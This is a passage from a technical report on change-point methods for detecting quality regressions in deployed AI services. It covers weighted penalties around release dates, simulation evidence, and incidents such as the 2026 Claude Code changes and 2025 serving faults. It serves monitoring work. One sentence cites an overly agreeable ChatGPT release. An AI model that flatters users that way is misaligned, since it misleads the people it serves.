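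|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, BIC | 9.6 | 9.6 | 5% | 22% | 94% |
| Constant, higher | 13 | 13 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| Pi-Change, β = λ = 9.6, spread of 3 days | 9.6 | 19.2 | 1% | 22% | 60% |
| Pi-Change, same λ and spread, lower β | 6.6 | 16.2 | 5% | 40% | 73% |
| Split allowance, release dates only | 7.5 | 11.1 | at most 5% | 34% | 90% |

Pi-Change with β = λ = 9.6 has fewer false alarms than the BIC penalty but is no better at catching drops on release dates. Compared with the constant penalty of 13, which has the same false-alarm rate, it catches one-point drops on release dates about twice as often. However, it misses 40% of two-point drops far from releases, compared with 15% for the constant penalty.

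At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the split allowance looks like the better compromise for a team that isn't sure when regressions begin. It loses only four percentage points on two-point drops away from releases, while the lowered version of Pi-Change loses 21. The split allowance's two penalties differ by 3.6, which is the discount for a date about six times as likely as the others to hold a change. Jacobs and Chen's *PiChange* (2026), an R package released in July, can also produce penalties like those in the last two rows, since users can set the minimum and maximum by hand, as described in CRAN's guide.

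The split allowance catches more one-point regressions overall than a constant penalty only if more than a third of them start on release dates. For two-point regressions, the threshold is about half.

These shares are much higher than the 17% implied by "six times as likely" because the prior odds determine which exact set of dates is most plausible, rather than whether anything changed. When a small drop starts on an ordinary day, the evidence for it is spread over many neighbouring days, so no single day may be plausible even if a change somewhere among them is. A penalty on single days doesn't account for this, so a discount taken directly from the prior odds favours release dates too much if the main aim is to notice that something changed.

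### Discounts that start at the release

A release can't affect scores that the team collected before it, but the Gaussian kernel lowers the penalty for a change as much in the days before the release as in the days after.

The proofs of the recursion and the pruning rule require only that g(t) depend on t alone, so the kernel can have any shape. A one-sided kernel is zero before the release and follows the usual curve from the release onwards. With β = λ = 9.6, the penalty is 19.2 on the day before the release, 9.6 at the release, and 13.4 three days after it. If noise makes a drop seem to begin slightly early, the method tends to place it at the release with a one-sided kernel, instead of just before. This kernel reduces false alarms modestly, from about 1.1% to 0.9% in the worked example.

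A one-sided kernel depends on the recorded release date being accurate. Providers may switch some users to a new version before announcing it, in which case the changelog gives outsiders a start date that is too late. A two-sided kernel, or a one-sided kernel that starts a few days before the announcement, is safer in that case. For a release that reaches users in stages, the team can use a flat discount over the days of the rollout, reduced by 2 ln k for k days. If a decline continues for weeks after the release, a single change point fits it poorly under any penalty.

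### Avoiding an error of one day

The centre of the kernel should be the last test run that the old version answered. People usually record a release by the first day it was live, which is one day later than the change point it would cause. If the provider's log gives day 46 as the release date and that day's test ran on the new version, the centre should be day 45. Choosing the centre therefore requires the time of the release as well as the date. If the test ran at 8 a.m. on day 46 and the release came at noon, the centre should be day 46.

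Software can reintroduce the error. *PiChange* matches each date the user enters to the nearest observation, which may come from after the release if the test failed to run the day before. It reports a change as the last day at the old level. In the example with dates in CRAN's guide, it outputs 19 February although the new level begins on 20 February. Jacobs and Chen report a change in the United Kingdom on 22 March 2020, which under this convention exactly matches the stay-at-home order of 23 March. Li and colleagues label a change by the first observation at the new level, so anyone combining their dates with PELT has to move them back by one observation.

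An error of one day in the release date has little effect on whether the team detects a small drop. Suppose the team uses penalties of 7.5 and 11.1 but enters day 91 for the release after day 90. A one-point drop at the release still has about a 32% chance of passing the lower penalty, compared with 34% if the date were right, because a change point at day 91 fits almost as well. The error is more likely to affect the reported date. With a three-point drop, moving the change point from day 90 to day 91 adds about 2.1 to the cost and saves 3.6 in penalty, so PELT would normally report day 91. This matches the date the team entered, so the output would not reveal the mistake. The team can check for this mistake by adding an artificial drop to a copy of the scores, starting with the first run on the new version, and confirming that the program places the change point exactly on the centre of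 the kernel.

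## What experiments on date-informed detection found

So far, the case for a date-informed penalty rests on calculations that assume well-behaved noise. Li and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated weather-station records, and Jacobs and Chen tested it on simulated records of sleep and activity. Both reported large improvements, but neither result shows that release dates would help detect more regressions. In the weather records, nearly all the improvement was in how accurately the method dated changes it would have found anyway. On the activity records, Jacobs and Chen did not compare the two methods on equal terms.

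### Documented dates in simulated weather records

Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 600 monthly temperatures. Each series had a seasonal cycle, some correlation between neighbouring months, and three upward shifts of equal size, at months 150, 300 and 450. An invented station history listed changes at months 75, 150, 250 and 550. Only month 150 matched a shift, so the history listed three changes that had no effect and missed two of the three shifts. An AI provider's changelog could easily have both faults to the same degree.

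Their factor of five for documented months lowers the penalty for a change point in those months by about 3.2. Their program explored possible segmentations at random for 100,000 steps and kept the best one. They did not search with PELT because their model also estimates the seasons and the correlation from the whole record.

The table gives the results for the documented shift at month 150. Shift sizes are in multiples of the standard deviation of the new noise added each month, and a shift counts as found only if the method reports the exact month.

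| Size of shift | Found, dates ignored | Found, dates used | Changes reported per series, dates ignored | Changes reported per series, dates used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 58.8% | 2.61 | 2.65 |
| 1.5 | 36.3% | 75.7% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 54.2% | 84.1% | 3.02 | 3.02 |

The improvement comes from the dates. At 1.5 noise units, Li and colleagues also tried three other penalties that ignore the dates, including BIC, and each detected the documented shift in 37% or 38% of the series. Using the dates did not make the two undocumented shifts harder to detect. At the same size, the method found the shift at month 300 in 41.7% of the series with the dates and 40.8% without them.

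But the last two columns show that the method reported almost the same number of changes with and without the dates. At 1.5 noise units without the dates, it reported three changes in nearly every series. On average, 1.14 of these matched the exact month of one of the three shifts, and the other 1.9 were in the wrong month. With the dates, 1.55 were exact and about 1.5 were in the wrong month. The dates mostly moved a reported change from a nearby month to month 150.

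The same movement explains the fall in false positives. Li and colleagues count a report one month off as a false positive, just like one in the middle of a stable stretch. The average chance of a false positive in any month without a shift fell from 0.31% to 0.25%, or from about 1.8 to 1.5 per series over roughly 594 such months. This drop is close to the number of changes that moved to the right month. At one noise unit, the method may also have detected a few new shifts, since the number of reported changes rose by 0.04 per series. New detections could account for less than a tenth of the rise in exact hits at month 150, unless the method also stopped reporting some other changes.

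A small discount can affect dating so much because the scores provide little information about the exact month of a shift. For a shift of 1.5 noise units, moving the change point by one month worsens the fit by 1.5² ≈ 2.3 on average, but noise gives this figure a standard deviation of about 3. A neighbouring month therefore often fits better than the true one, and a discount of 3.2 is often enough to change which month is chosen.

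Detecting the shift was much easier. With 150 months on either side, a shift of 1.5 noise units has a noise-free gain of about 70 after correcting for the correlation, well above BIC's penalty of 12.8 for 600 observations. The one-point drop in the worked example is only half a noise unit, and its gain of 5.4 is below the penalty. Using release dates might make it possible to detect a drop like that, but Li and colleagues did not simulate any shifts that small.

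Their theory is consistent with this. As the record gets longer, the estimated number of changes becomes correct with or without documentation. The guarantee for the estimated dates is weaker, since it only limits the error to some fixed number of months. Only observations close to a shift help to date it, so documentation can still make the dates more accurate even in a very long record.

The three-point drop in the worked example is about 1.5 noise units, so an AI team might see a similar improvement in how often the search returns the exact day. However, the simulation did not include harmless documented dates close to real shifts, where a discount does the most harm. Every harmless date was at least 50 months from a real shift, so the discount could not pull a shift's estimated date towards a harmless one, as it pulled the estimate for the two-point drop on day 96 towards the release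 after day 90. Li and colleagues found no increase in false detections at the three harmless dates, but this result might not hold for a provider that releases something every two weeks.

### A second series can help as much as documentation

Each simulated station also had a second series, for daily low temperatures, which shifted at months 150, 300 and 375. Li and colleagues searched the two series together, with a prior that favoured simultaneous shifts. At 1.5 noise units and without documentation, the joint search found the month-150 shift in the daily highs in 66.7% of simulations, compared with 36.3% when the highs were searched alone. Adding the documented dates raised the joint search's detection rate to 81.1%.

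This is encouraging for a team that tracks several scores, since one release can affect many of them. The benefit was larger when the two series moved in opposite directions. Their noise was positively correlated, so a shift in the same direction could look like noise. A release that raises the coding score and lowers the truthfulness score might therefore be easier to identify than one that lowers both.

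The joint search also made a new kind of mistake by reporting shifts in a series that had not changed. At month 450, only the daily highs shifted, but the method reported a shift in the daily lows in 21.3% of simulations without documentation and 15.2% with it. A team using this method on evaluation scores could wrongly conclude that a real regression in one skill had also affected another.

### The Tuscaloosa record

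Li and colleagues then analysed 114 years of monthly temperatures from Tuscaloosa, Alabama. The station moved in November 1921, March 1939, June 1956 and May 1987, and received new instruments in November 1956 and May 1987. The separate searches gave these results:

| Series | Station history ignored | Station history used |
|---|---|---|
| Daily highs | March 1957, January 1990 | November 1956, May 1987 |
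| Daily lows | February 1918, July 1957, January 1990 | November 1921, June 1956, May 1987 |

The number of changes stayed the same, and every one moved to a documented date. The 1918 change moved by 45 months and the 1990 changes by 32 months. The estimated shifts were between about 0.4 and 1.0 noise units, so the temperatures alone showed only roughly when they began.

The new dates are plausible because moving a thermometer can shift its readings, but without the discount the search put all five changes on other dates. The method did not report a change at every documented date, as it found none at the 1939 move.

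When Li and colleagues searched the two series jointly, they found a third change in the daily highs, with or without the station history. Adding the second series led to this detection, and using the station history only moved its date from February 1918 to November 1921.

Li and colleagues also subtracted the average of three nearby stations, much as a monitoring team might subtract a fixed reference model's score. The number of changes rose to 12, but only two were on documented dates for Tuscaloosa. They suspect that several of the others are errors in the data, and one is close to a documented change at a reference station.

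### Pi-Change on simulated sleep records

Jacobs and Chen simulated 3,000 week-long records from a wrist-worn activity monitor, with one reading per minute. Each record contained 20 real changes. The researchers wanted to find the 13 that marked falling asleep or waking up, but not the seven that marked changes in activity during the day. They made 1,000 records at each of three levels of contrast between day and night.

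One version of Pi-Change used expected times within ten minutes of the true sleep and wake times, while the other used times that were wrong by 60 to 120 minutes. Both used a spread of 30 minutes. PELT used no expected times, and its constant penalty equalled the lowest value of Pi-Change's penalty.

A sleep or wake time counted as missed if no reported change fell within 90 minutes of it. Jacobs and Chen sorted the false positives into three kinds. "Clustered" ones were extra reports near a sleep or wake time that the method had already found, "irrelevant" ones were near a real daytime change, and "stray" ones were near no real change. The table gives averages per record, with dating error in minutes.

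| Contrast | Method | Missed, out of 13 | Clustered | Irrelevant | Stray | Dating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pi-Change, accurate times | 0.55 | 0 | 1.48 | 0.003 | 2.3 |
| Low | Pi-Change, displaced times | 1.24 | 0 | 1.51 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| Low | PELT | 1.74 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 3.39 | 13.2 |
| Moderate | Pi-Change, accurate times | 0.004 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.001 | 1.6 |
| Moderate | Pi-Change, displaced times | 0.06 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
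| Moderate | PELT | 1.53 | 1.37 | 0.54 | 2.89 | 7.2 |
| High | Pi-Change, accurate times | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.0 |
| High | Pi-Change, displaced times | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| High | PELT | 1.59 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 2.53 | 5.3 |

Pi-Change looks far better than PELT on everything except irrelevant changes. But its penalty was higher than PELT's over most of each record, and the study did not include a constant penalty with the same false-alarm rate.

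The displaced version of Pi-Change is close to that missing comparison. With a spread of 30 minutes, 86% of the extra penalty remains at the true change when the expected time is 60 minutes off, and practically all of it remains when the expected time is 120 minutes off. The displaced version therefore penalised changes at the true sleep and wake times almost as heavily as changes at any other minute. At high contrast it still found all 13 true changes, with almost no stray ones. A higher constant penalty might well have done the same, in which case most of Pi-Change's advantage at high contrast does not come from knowing the expected times.

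Accurate times helped most at low contrast, where changes were hardest to see, as expected from the calculations for release dates. The version with accurate times missed 0.55 changes per record there, while the version with displaced times missed 1.24. This is the study's best evidence for the value of prior dates, because the two versions differed only in those dates.

### PELT's unexplained misses

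PELT's missed changes are harder to understand than its false positives. At high contrast, PELT missed an average of 1.59 of the 13 changes and Pi-Change missed none, even though PELT had the lower penalty.

These changes should have been easy to detect. In the middle of the high-contrast settings, three-quarters of the readings are above zero by day and one-quarter by night, and the nonzero readings are about nine times as large by day. With six hours of readings on either side, a change point at the moment of falling asleep improves the fit by about 190 on the likelihood scale that Jacobs and Chen use. The penalty on that scale is at most about 45, so an exact search should almost never leave out such a change.

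The misses were also concentrated in certain records. Jacobs and Chen report that PELT missed at least one desired change in about a quarter of the records at moderate and high contrast. The average over all records was 1.59 misses, so the affected records averaged about six each. This looks more like a search that failed in certain records than a penalty that was slightly too low. Possible causes include faulty pruning and numerical trouble with certain settings, but the published results do not show whether either is responsible.

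Anyone who has the simulation code can check PELT's result on a record where it missed several changes by computing the total cost plus constant penalty for the segmentation that Pi-Change returned. If this total is lower than the one for PELT's own segmentation, then PELT did not return the best segmentation, and the comparison partly measures a software fault. Until someone runs this check, the PELT rows in the table are weak evidence about constant penalties in general.

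### Real changes that the study counts as errors

The seven daytime changes in each record were real changes in the distribution of the readings. Jacobs and Chen count reports of them as false positives because their aim was to find sleep, which is sensible for a sleep study. A monitor for silent regressions, by contrast, should report unexpected changes, because a regression that begins between releases may be the one the team most needs to hear about.

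If we count the daytime changes as real, Pi-Change still does better than PELT on the published figures. At high contrast, its accurate version found about 14.4 of the 20 real changes and PELT found about 11.7, assuming that no two reports refer to the same daytime change. But Pi-Change missed at least 5.6 of the seven daytime changes. Some were too small for any method to find, since the activity levels before and after them came from the same range. Without a properly matched constant penalty, we can't tell how many of the others it missed because its penalty was higher away from the expected times.

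Every expected time in Jacobs and Chen's simulation also had a real change near it, even in the displaced version. But a list of AI releases will include many that did no harm, and they did not test how often Pi-Change reports a change at an expected time when nothing happened. Li and colleagues' simulation, with three harmless dates out of four, is closer to the monitoring problem in this respect.

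### Wars, oil prices and lockdowns

Jacobs and Chen also applied Pi-Change to three historical data sets. Nobody knows the true change points in these data sets, so the results show how the method behaves but not how often it is right.

The first data set contains combat deaths in conflicts between 1816 and 2007. Jacobs and Chen gave Pi-Change two expected dates, 1914 and 1939, and it reported changes in 1913 and 1946. PELT reported the same two changes and several more. The dates did not help Pi-Change find any change that PELT missed, and a higher constant penalty might have removed the extra changes just as well. The choice of dates is also open to Hansen's objection about the 1974 oil shock, since anyone who chooses 1914 and 1939 already knows how deadly those wars were.

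For daily movements in the oil price from 2000 to 2009, the expected dates included those of Hurricane Katrina and the approximate start of the 2008 recession. Both methods detected changes on 17 May 2004 and 23 October 2007. Pi-Change dated the end of the turbulent period to 27 January 2009, and PELT dated it to 4 June 2009. Jacobs and Chen conclude that the expected dates had little influence, because none of the three changes was close to any of those dates.

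That conclusion may be too strong for the last change. Jacobs and Chen's worked code uses a spread of 130 trading days, so wide that the discount for 1 July 2008 still lowers the penalty well into 2009. By their formula, the penalty was lower in late January than in early June by about a third of λ, the maximum extra penalty. The methods disagreed on only one change, and Pi-Change placed it closer to an expected date, as would happen if the discount had moved it.

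The third data set tracks visits to workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the United Kingdom, all four changes that Pi-Change reported were within 11 days of one of the eight policy dates. For the United States, however, the output published by Jacobs and Chen lists 12 changes, seven of which are more than 30 days from any of the five expected dates. Some are close to holidays, such as those on 22 November 2021 and 1 January 2022.

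The American result is partly reassuring because it shows that Pi-Change can report changes nobody listed in advance if they are large enough. PELT reported several more in the national series, and Jacobs and Chen regard these extra changes as short-lived fluctuations that Pi-Change successfully removed. In a score series, such a fluctuation might be a serving fault that lasted two weeks. The analysis could not have separated out anything that short, since it required every segment to last at least 30 days.

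### No test yet on AI evaluation scores

No published study appears to have applied a date-informed penalty to repeated evaluation scores from a deployed AI model. The closest work has only some of these elements.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used change-point software to study a model during training. The researchers compared how well the model predicted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at successive checkpoints, and searched for the point where the two began to separate. They used binary segmentation, though their software also offered PELT. The study had no release dates, and it aimed to find when the model learned something rather than when a service got worse.

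AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a public service that monitored 25 deployed models in November 2026. It looks for sustained falls in daily scores and sudden collapses in hourly ones. Its operators tested the hourly detector by inserting 22 artificial falls into past records, and it caught them all. Each was a fall from 100 to 50, which is far easier to detect than a drop of one or two points. The description mentions no reduced penalty for change points at release dates.

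*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats monitoring as a search for a shift at an unknown time. None of this work shows whether known dates would improve the search, so the evidence for date-informed penalties on AI scores so far consists of calculations and results from other fields.

### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing test needs score series in which the experimenters control every change. They could collect a large pool of graded answers from a model they can download and run themselves, and another from a slightly damaged copy. They could then build thousands of artificial 120-day records by drawing 500 answers for each day. In a record with a regression, the draws would switch from the original model's pool to the damaged copy's on a chosen day.

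Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a set of small, controlled changes to models that includes fine-tuning (further training) and pruning (removing some of the weights). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the same set to test another detector. Both projects test whether a detector can identify that a model has changed. To use the set to test regression detection, experimenters would first have to measure how much each change lowers the evaluation score, then keep the ones that lower it by about one, two or three points.

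Drawing answers from a pool produces independent noise, which is the easy case, so a second stage should use real scores collected day by day, including some from commercial services. To lower a pass rate from 70% to 69%, experimenters can turn each pass into a fail with a probability of 1 in 70 from the chosen day onwards. This preserves any correlation and unusual days in the real series. Experimenters can measure a reliable false-alarm rate on a frozen model run on their own machines, although its noise may be milder than a commercial service's. An unmodified commercial series is unsuitable for this because the provider may have changed the model without saying so.

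The release dates should come from real changelogs, fixed before anyone looks at the scores, and most of the releases should be harmless. The regressions then need to start in different places:

| Where the regression starts | What the records measure |
|---|---|
| On a release date | The benefit of the lower penalty |
| Two to six days after a harmless release | How often the method blames the wrong event |
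| Far from any release | The cost of the higher penalty |
| Nowhere | The false-alarm rate |

Experiments should run at least three methods on every record: PELT with a constant penalty, the date-informed penalty, and the date-informed penalty with the release dates shuffled. The shuffled version has as many discounted days but no useful information. If it performs as well as the version with the real dates, the dates are not responsible for any improvement over PELT. All three should use the same segment cost and an exact search. Setting the minimum and maximum to the same value, using the manual settings in CRAN's guide, should make the same program apply a constant penalty, which would rule out differences between implementations.

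The experimenters should then adjust each method's penalty until it raises a false alarm in 5% of unchanged records. With 2,000 such records, they would know the rate to within about one percentage point. They should compare the methods on a separate set of records. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* observes that researchers often judge drift detectors by their accuracy on artificial shifts and overlook the false alarms that build up in continuous use.

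The scoring should measure whether the method detects a regression separately from how accurately it dates it, which exact-month scoring cannot do. A regression would count as detected if the method reported a drop in scores within, say, ten days of its start. Among the detected regressions, the experimenters would measure the dating error in days and the share that the method dated to a harmless release. Every planted regression would count as real, whether or not it started near a release.

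By the earlier calculations, splitting the false-alarm allowance between release dates and other days should raise the chance of catching a one-point drop on a release date from 22% to 34%. The experiment could probably confirm a difference of that size with about 60 records containing such a drop, because both methods search the same records. The chance of catching a two-point drop far from a release should fall from 94% to 90%, and confirming this smaller difference would take about 200 records.

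The measured gains and losses would also test the earlier estimate that the discount helps overall with one-point drops only if more than a third of them begin on release dates. But the experimenters choose where to plant the regressions, so the true share has to come from the history of real incidents.

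## Whether real regressions fall on known release dates

Nobody appears to have published a census of regressions in deployed models. The evidence on when they begin comes from some outside audits and a few incidents whose start dates a provider later disclosed.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which Claude models read and edit files and run commands over long sessions. In March 2026 users complained that its work had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

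On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. A message in the product explained the change. Most users kept the new default, but enough users objected that Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to speed up sessions left idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. As a result, Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its own edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

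On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final reply. Together with other prompt edits, this instruction made the models write worse code, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Only this change shipped with a new model, Opus 4.7.

Each change got through Anthropic's testing for a different reason. Tests showed that medium effort was slightly less intelligent, but the company accepted the loss in return for speed. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The prompt edit passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the regression only when they removed lines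 from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A team that tested the models through the API would have seen none of this, because all three changes were in the products built around the models. To catch the idle-session bug, it would have had to run its test inside Claude Code and leave each session alone for over an hour before asking anything.

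The prompt edit looks like the ideal case for a date-informed penalty because it caused a modest drop on a public release date. Suppose the 3% means three percentage points, and the team from the worked example had been running its 500 items through Claude Code. With 90 stable days before the release, the four days until the fix would give a noise-free gain of about 8.2. That exceeds the split allowance's penalty of 7.5 for release dates but not the ordinary penalty of 9.6, so the method would have detected the drop only with the release-date penalty.

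But the team would not have had 90 stable days. The default effort had changed back on 7 April, which left only nine days at the new level before the release. That reduces the gain to about 5.9, which is below either penalty. Between 4 March and 20 April, Claude Code had three harmful changes and three fixes, spaced 3 to 22 days apart.

Some customers could also have missed the date, because the new prompt affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7. A customer who monitored Opus 4.6 and listed only that model's releases would have had no entry for 16 April.

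### Infrastructure faults in summer 2025

Anthropic blamed an earlier run of poor answers, in August and September 2025, entirely on faults in its serving infrastructure. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three of these faults.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more. According to InfoQ, the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

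On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made the server discard the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024 and removed it on 26 August, believing that they had fixed the cause. The second regression therefore began with a clean-up, and few people would think to list its date as risky.

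Customers learned the dates late. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice, public by 30 August, that dated one problem with Opus 4.1 to the 56.5 hours from the evening of 25 August. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found this notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, and Anthropic had stressed that it does not change a model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic kept to this, but the answers still got worse. The wait was longer for Sonnet 4, whose fault began on 5 August. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), first gives that date in an entry from 9 September, five weeks after the fault began and several days after the first fix.

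According to McAllister, negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change because Anthropic had no clear way to match user reports to its recent infrastructure changes. A change-point search with a list of dates would make that match, provided that someone had included the routine load-balancing change in the list.

Even with a perfect list of release dates, the method would not have detected the first weeks of the misrouting. Only 0.8% of requests were misrouted then, so even if all of them had failed, a 70% pass rate would have fallen by only 0.56 points. With 90 days of earlier scores and the 24 days from 5 to 28 August, the gain from adding a change point on 5 August would be about 1.4, below the 3.84 required for a single known date. The load-balancing change on 29 August could have had a much larger effect, so that date would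 have been more useful to know.

The rate of misrouting also varied by provider. McAllister reports that it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If a team had run the same test through both Anthropic and Amazon, a fall in only one series of scores would have suggested a problem with the servers instead of the model.

### How many of these dates were on a list

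The two episodes contain seven dated changes, counting the load-balancing change separately from the fault it made worse. The table sorts them by where someone could have found the date on the day of the change. The entries about internal records are partly inference, since Anthropic has not published its deployment log.

| Change | Began | Ended | Where the date could be found |
|---|---|---|---|
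| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Public release of Opus 4.7 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Notice inside Claude Code |
| New token-selection code | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Internal log, as a change to how the model picks words |
| Idle-session change | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Internal log, as an efficiency improvement |
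| Wrong TPU setting | 25 August 2025 | 28 August for Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Internal log at most, as performance work |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | First fix on 4 September | Internal log at most, with no expected effect on answers |
| Load-balancing change | 29 August 2025 | First fix on 4 September | Internal log, as routine maintenance |

Only one of the seven regressions came with a public model release. A customer who also recorded notices inside the product would have had dates for two. An engineer searching the internal log for changes that might affect answers could reasonably have picked out a third, the new token-selection code. For the other four, nobody appears to have expected the answers to change.

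One in seven is 14%, well below the share needed to justify the split allowance (about a third for one-point drops and a half for two-point drops). But with only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from below 1% to 58% even if the cases were independent. They aren't really independent, as they come from one company and two bad periods.

The choice of cases probably makes release dates look less important than they are. Companies write long public reports about faults that puzzled them, and a fault on a release day is less puzzling. When a new model is worse than its predecessor at some task, people tend to describe this as a property of that model, and nobody writes an incident report. The overly agreeable ChatGPT release that OpenAI described in 2025 is an exception, and adding it would raise the count to two in eight.

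### What the hourly probes detected

The audit by Chauvin and colleagues was much broader, covering 189 endpoints at ten providers, but not Anthropic. They found their 37 suspected changes on 29 of those endpoints.

The hourly probe uses token probabilities, which some APIs return as logarithms for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the calculation depends on which other requests the server is handling and which chips it uses. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged each token's readings over 24 hours before comparing one day with the next. They then averaged the absolute differences across all the tokens.

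The audit flagged a change only if the difference in log probability was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means that a token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. These limits are strict, so the audit probably left out many smaller changes.

Such a probe can react to changes that make no practical difference. In laboratory tests it could usually detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. One of the 37 flags came from an endpoint where the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. The probe can also miss changes that matter, such as one that makes a model stop writing sooner but leaves the first token of its reply the same. A flag is therefore only a reason to examine the evaluation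 scores around that date.

The audit does give a rough idea of how often services change. Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, it found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or about 0.28 per 120-day record. BIC's penalty corresponds to roughly one expected change per record, which is already more than the audit found, and regressions are rarer still because they make up only some of the flagged changes.

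Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because the audit tracked many more endpoints at companies that host such models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together accounted for only 37 of the 189 endpoints and three of the changes. But they also had fewer changes per endpoint, about 0.27 per year compared with about 1.1 at the other seven providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

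These 34 changes matter for the question of dates because the company that hosts an open-weight model is often not its developer. The developer's release calendar gives the date the weights came out, but not the date a hosting company switched to lower-precision weights or installed new serving software. Nebius, one of the hosts that declined to give details, told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. They plotted the dates of all 37 changes but did not compare them with the hosts' changelogs. That comparison would be an easy way to estimate what share of changes a public list covers.

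### Scores before and after announced releases

GardenBench appears to provide a direct example of a drop near a known date. During a trial run from 20 to 28 July 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drop between 26 and 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since its launch. The researchers suggest that these changes may have caused the drop.

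The evidence for this is weak. The model's score on 26 July, almost 75%, was its highest so far, and a record score is usually followed by a lower one. By the earlier estimate, scores on a test of this size have a day-to-day standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The best of nine scores from an unchanged model would then be nearly five points above its average. The trial ended the day before the announcement, so it has no later scores to compare. In the second half of August the model averaged 73%, which does not suggest a large lasting decline, although the set of tests may have changed in between.

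If the alterations lowered the score, the announcement came at least two days late, and a one-sided discount starting on 29 July would have left the full penalty in place on the day the score fell. On 29 July OpenAI also published an engineering article, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), about optimisations to the models and the software that runs them. The article may or may not concern the same alterations.

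The audit of open-model families by Fan and colleagues gives firmer evidence that scores change when one generation replaces another. All five scores fell between the second and third generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the truthfulness score dropped from 51.3 to 24.7 although the number of parameters stayed the same. Across the four families, 13 of the 40 score changes were drops of three points or more, though sampling noise will account for some of the smaller drops.

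A date-informed penalty adds little in such cases because the changes are so large. In the worked example, an eight-point drop, about the average movement in that audit, would give a gain of about 15 from a single day's score, which exceeds the BIC penalty even without using release dates. Customers would also usually know that they had moved to a new generation, since it has a new name, and could test it before switching.

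A well-known 2023 study has the same limitation. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, it found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. It showed early on that a newer version can do worse on a task, but it provides little evidence about when regressions begin in a model whose name stays the same.

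A lower penalty would be most useful for detecting modest regressions that coincide with smaller, announced updates. The record has very few measured examples, and the clearest is the 3% drop from the April prompt edit.

### The dates available to a provider

A provider's deployment log would have contained most or all of the seven dates, along with a great many harmless ones. Claude Code, for example, went from version 2.1.101, which contained the fix of 10 April, to version 2.1.116 by 20 April. At that rate of fifteen versions in ten days, four months would bring about 180 versions, far too many for a useful list.

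The table shows how unreliable it can be to judge which changes could plausibly affect behaviour and keep only those. This remedy would have kept the prompt edit and the lower reasoning effort, but probably thrown out the idle-session change and the load-balancing change.

Separating the scores by chip type may work better than judging the changes. McAllister describes a service that runs on three types of chip, each needing its own optimisations, and some of the 2025 faults affected only one type. If the provider kept a separate score series for each type, each series would need only the changes made to that hardware, but using several series requires a higher penalty.

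If a provider already suspects a change, it can run the old and new versions side by side, which is a much stronger method than searching for change points. With about 3,700 independent items per version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop from 70% at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly a week of the example team's daily testing per version, but the provider could do it all in one day, before the release. It would need fewer items if it gave both versions the same ones. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A provider therefore needs the change-point search mainly for changes it did not think worth testing, which are the least likely to be on a list of suspicious dates.

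Anthropic also plans to gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence, so that it can catch problems sooner. This should help users, but it means that each of these changes will take effect over a period rather than on a single date.

### The dates available to a customer

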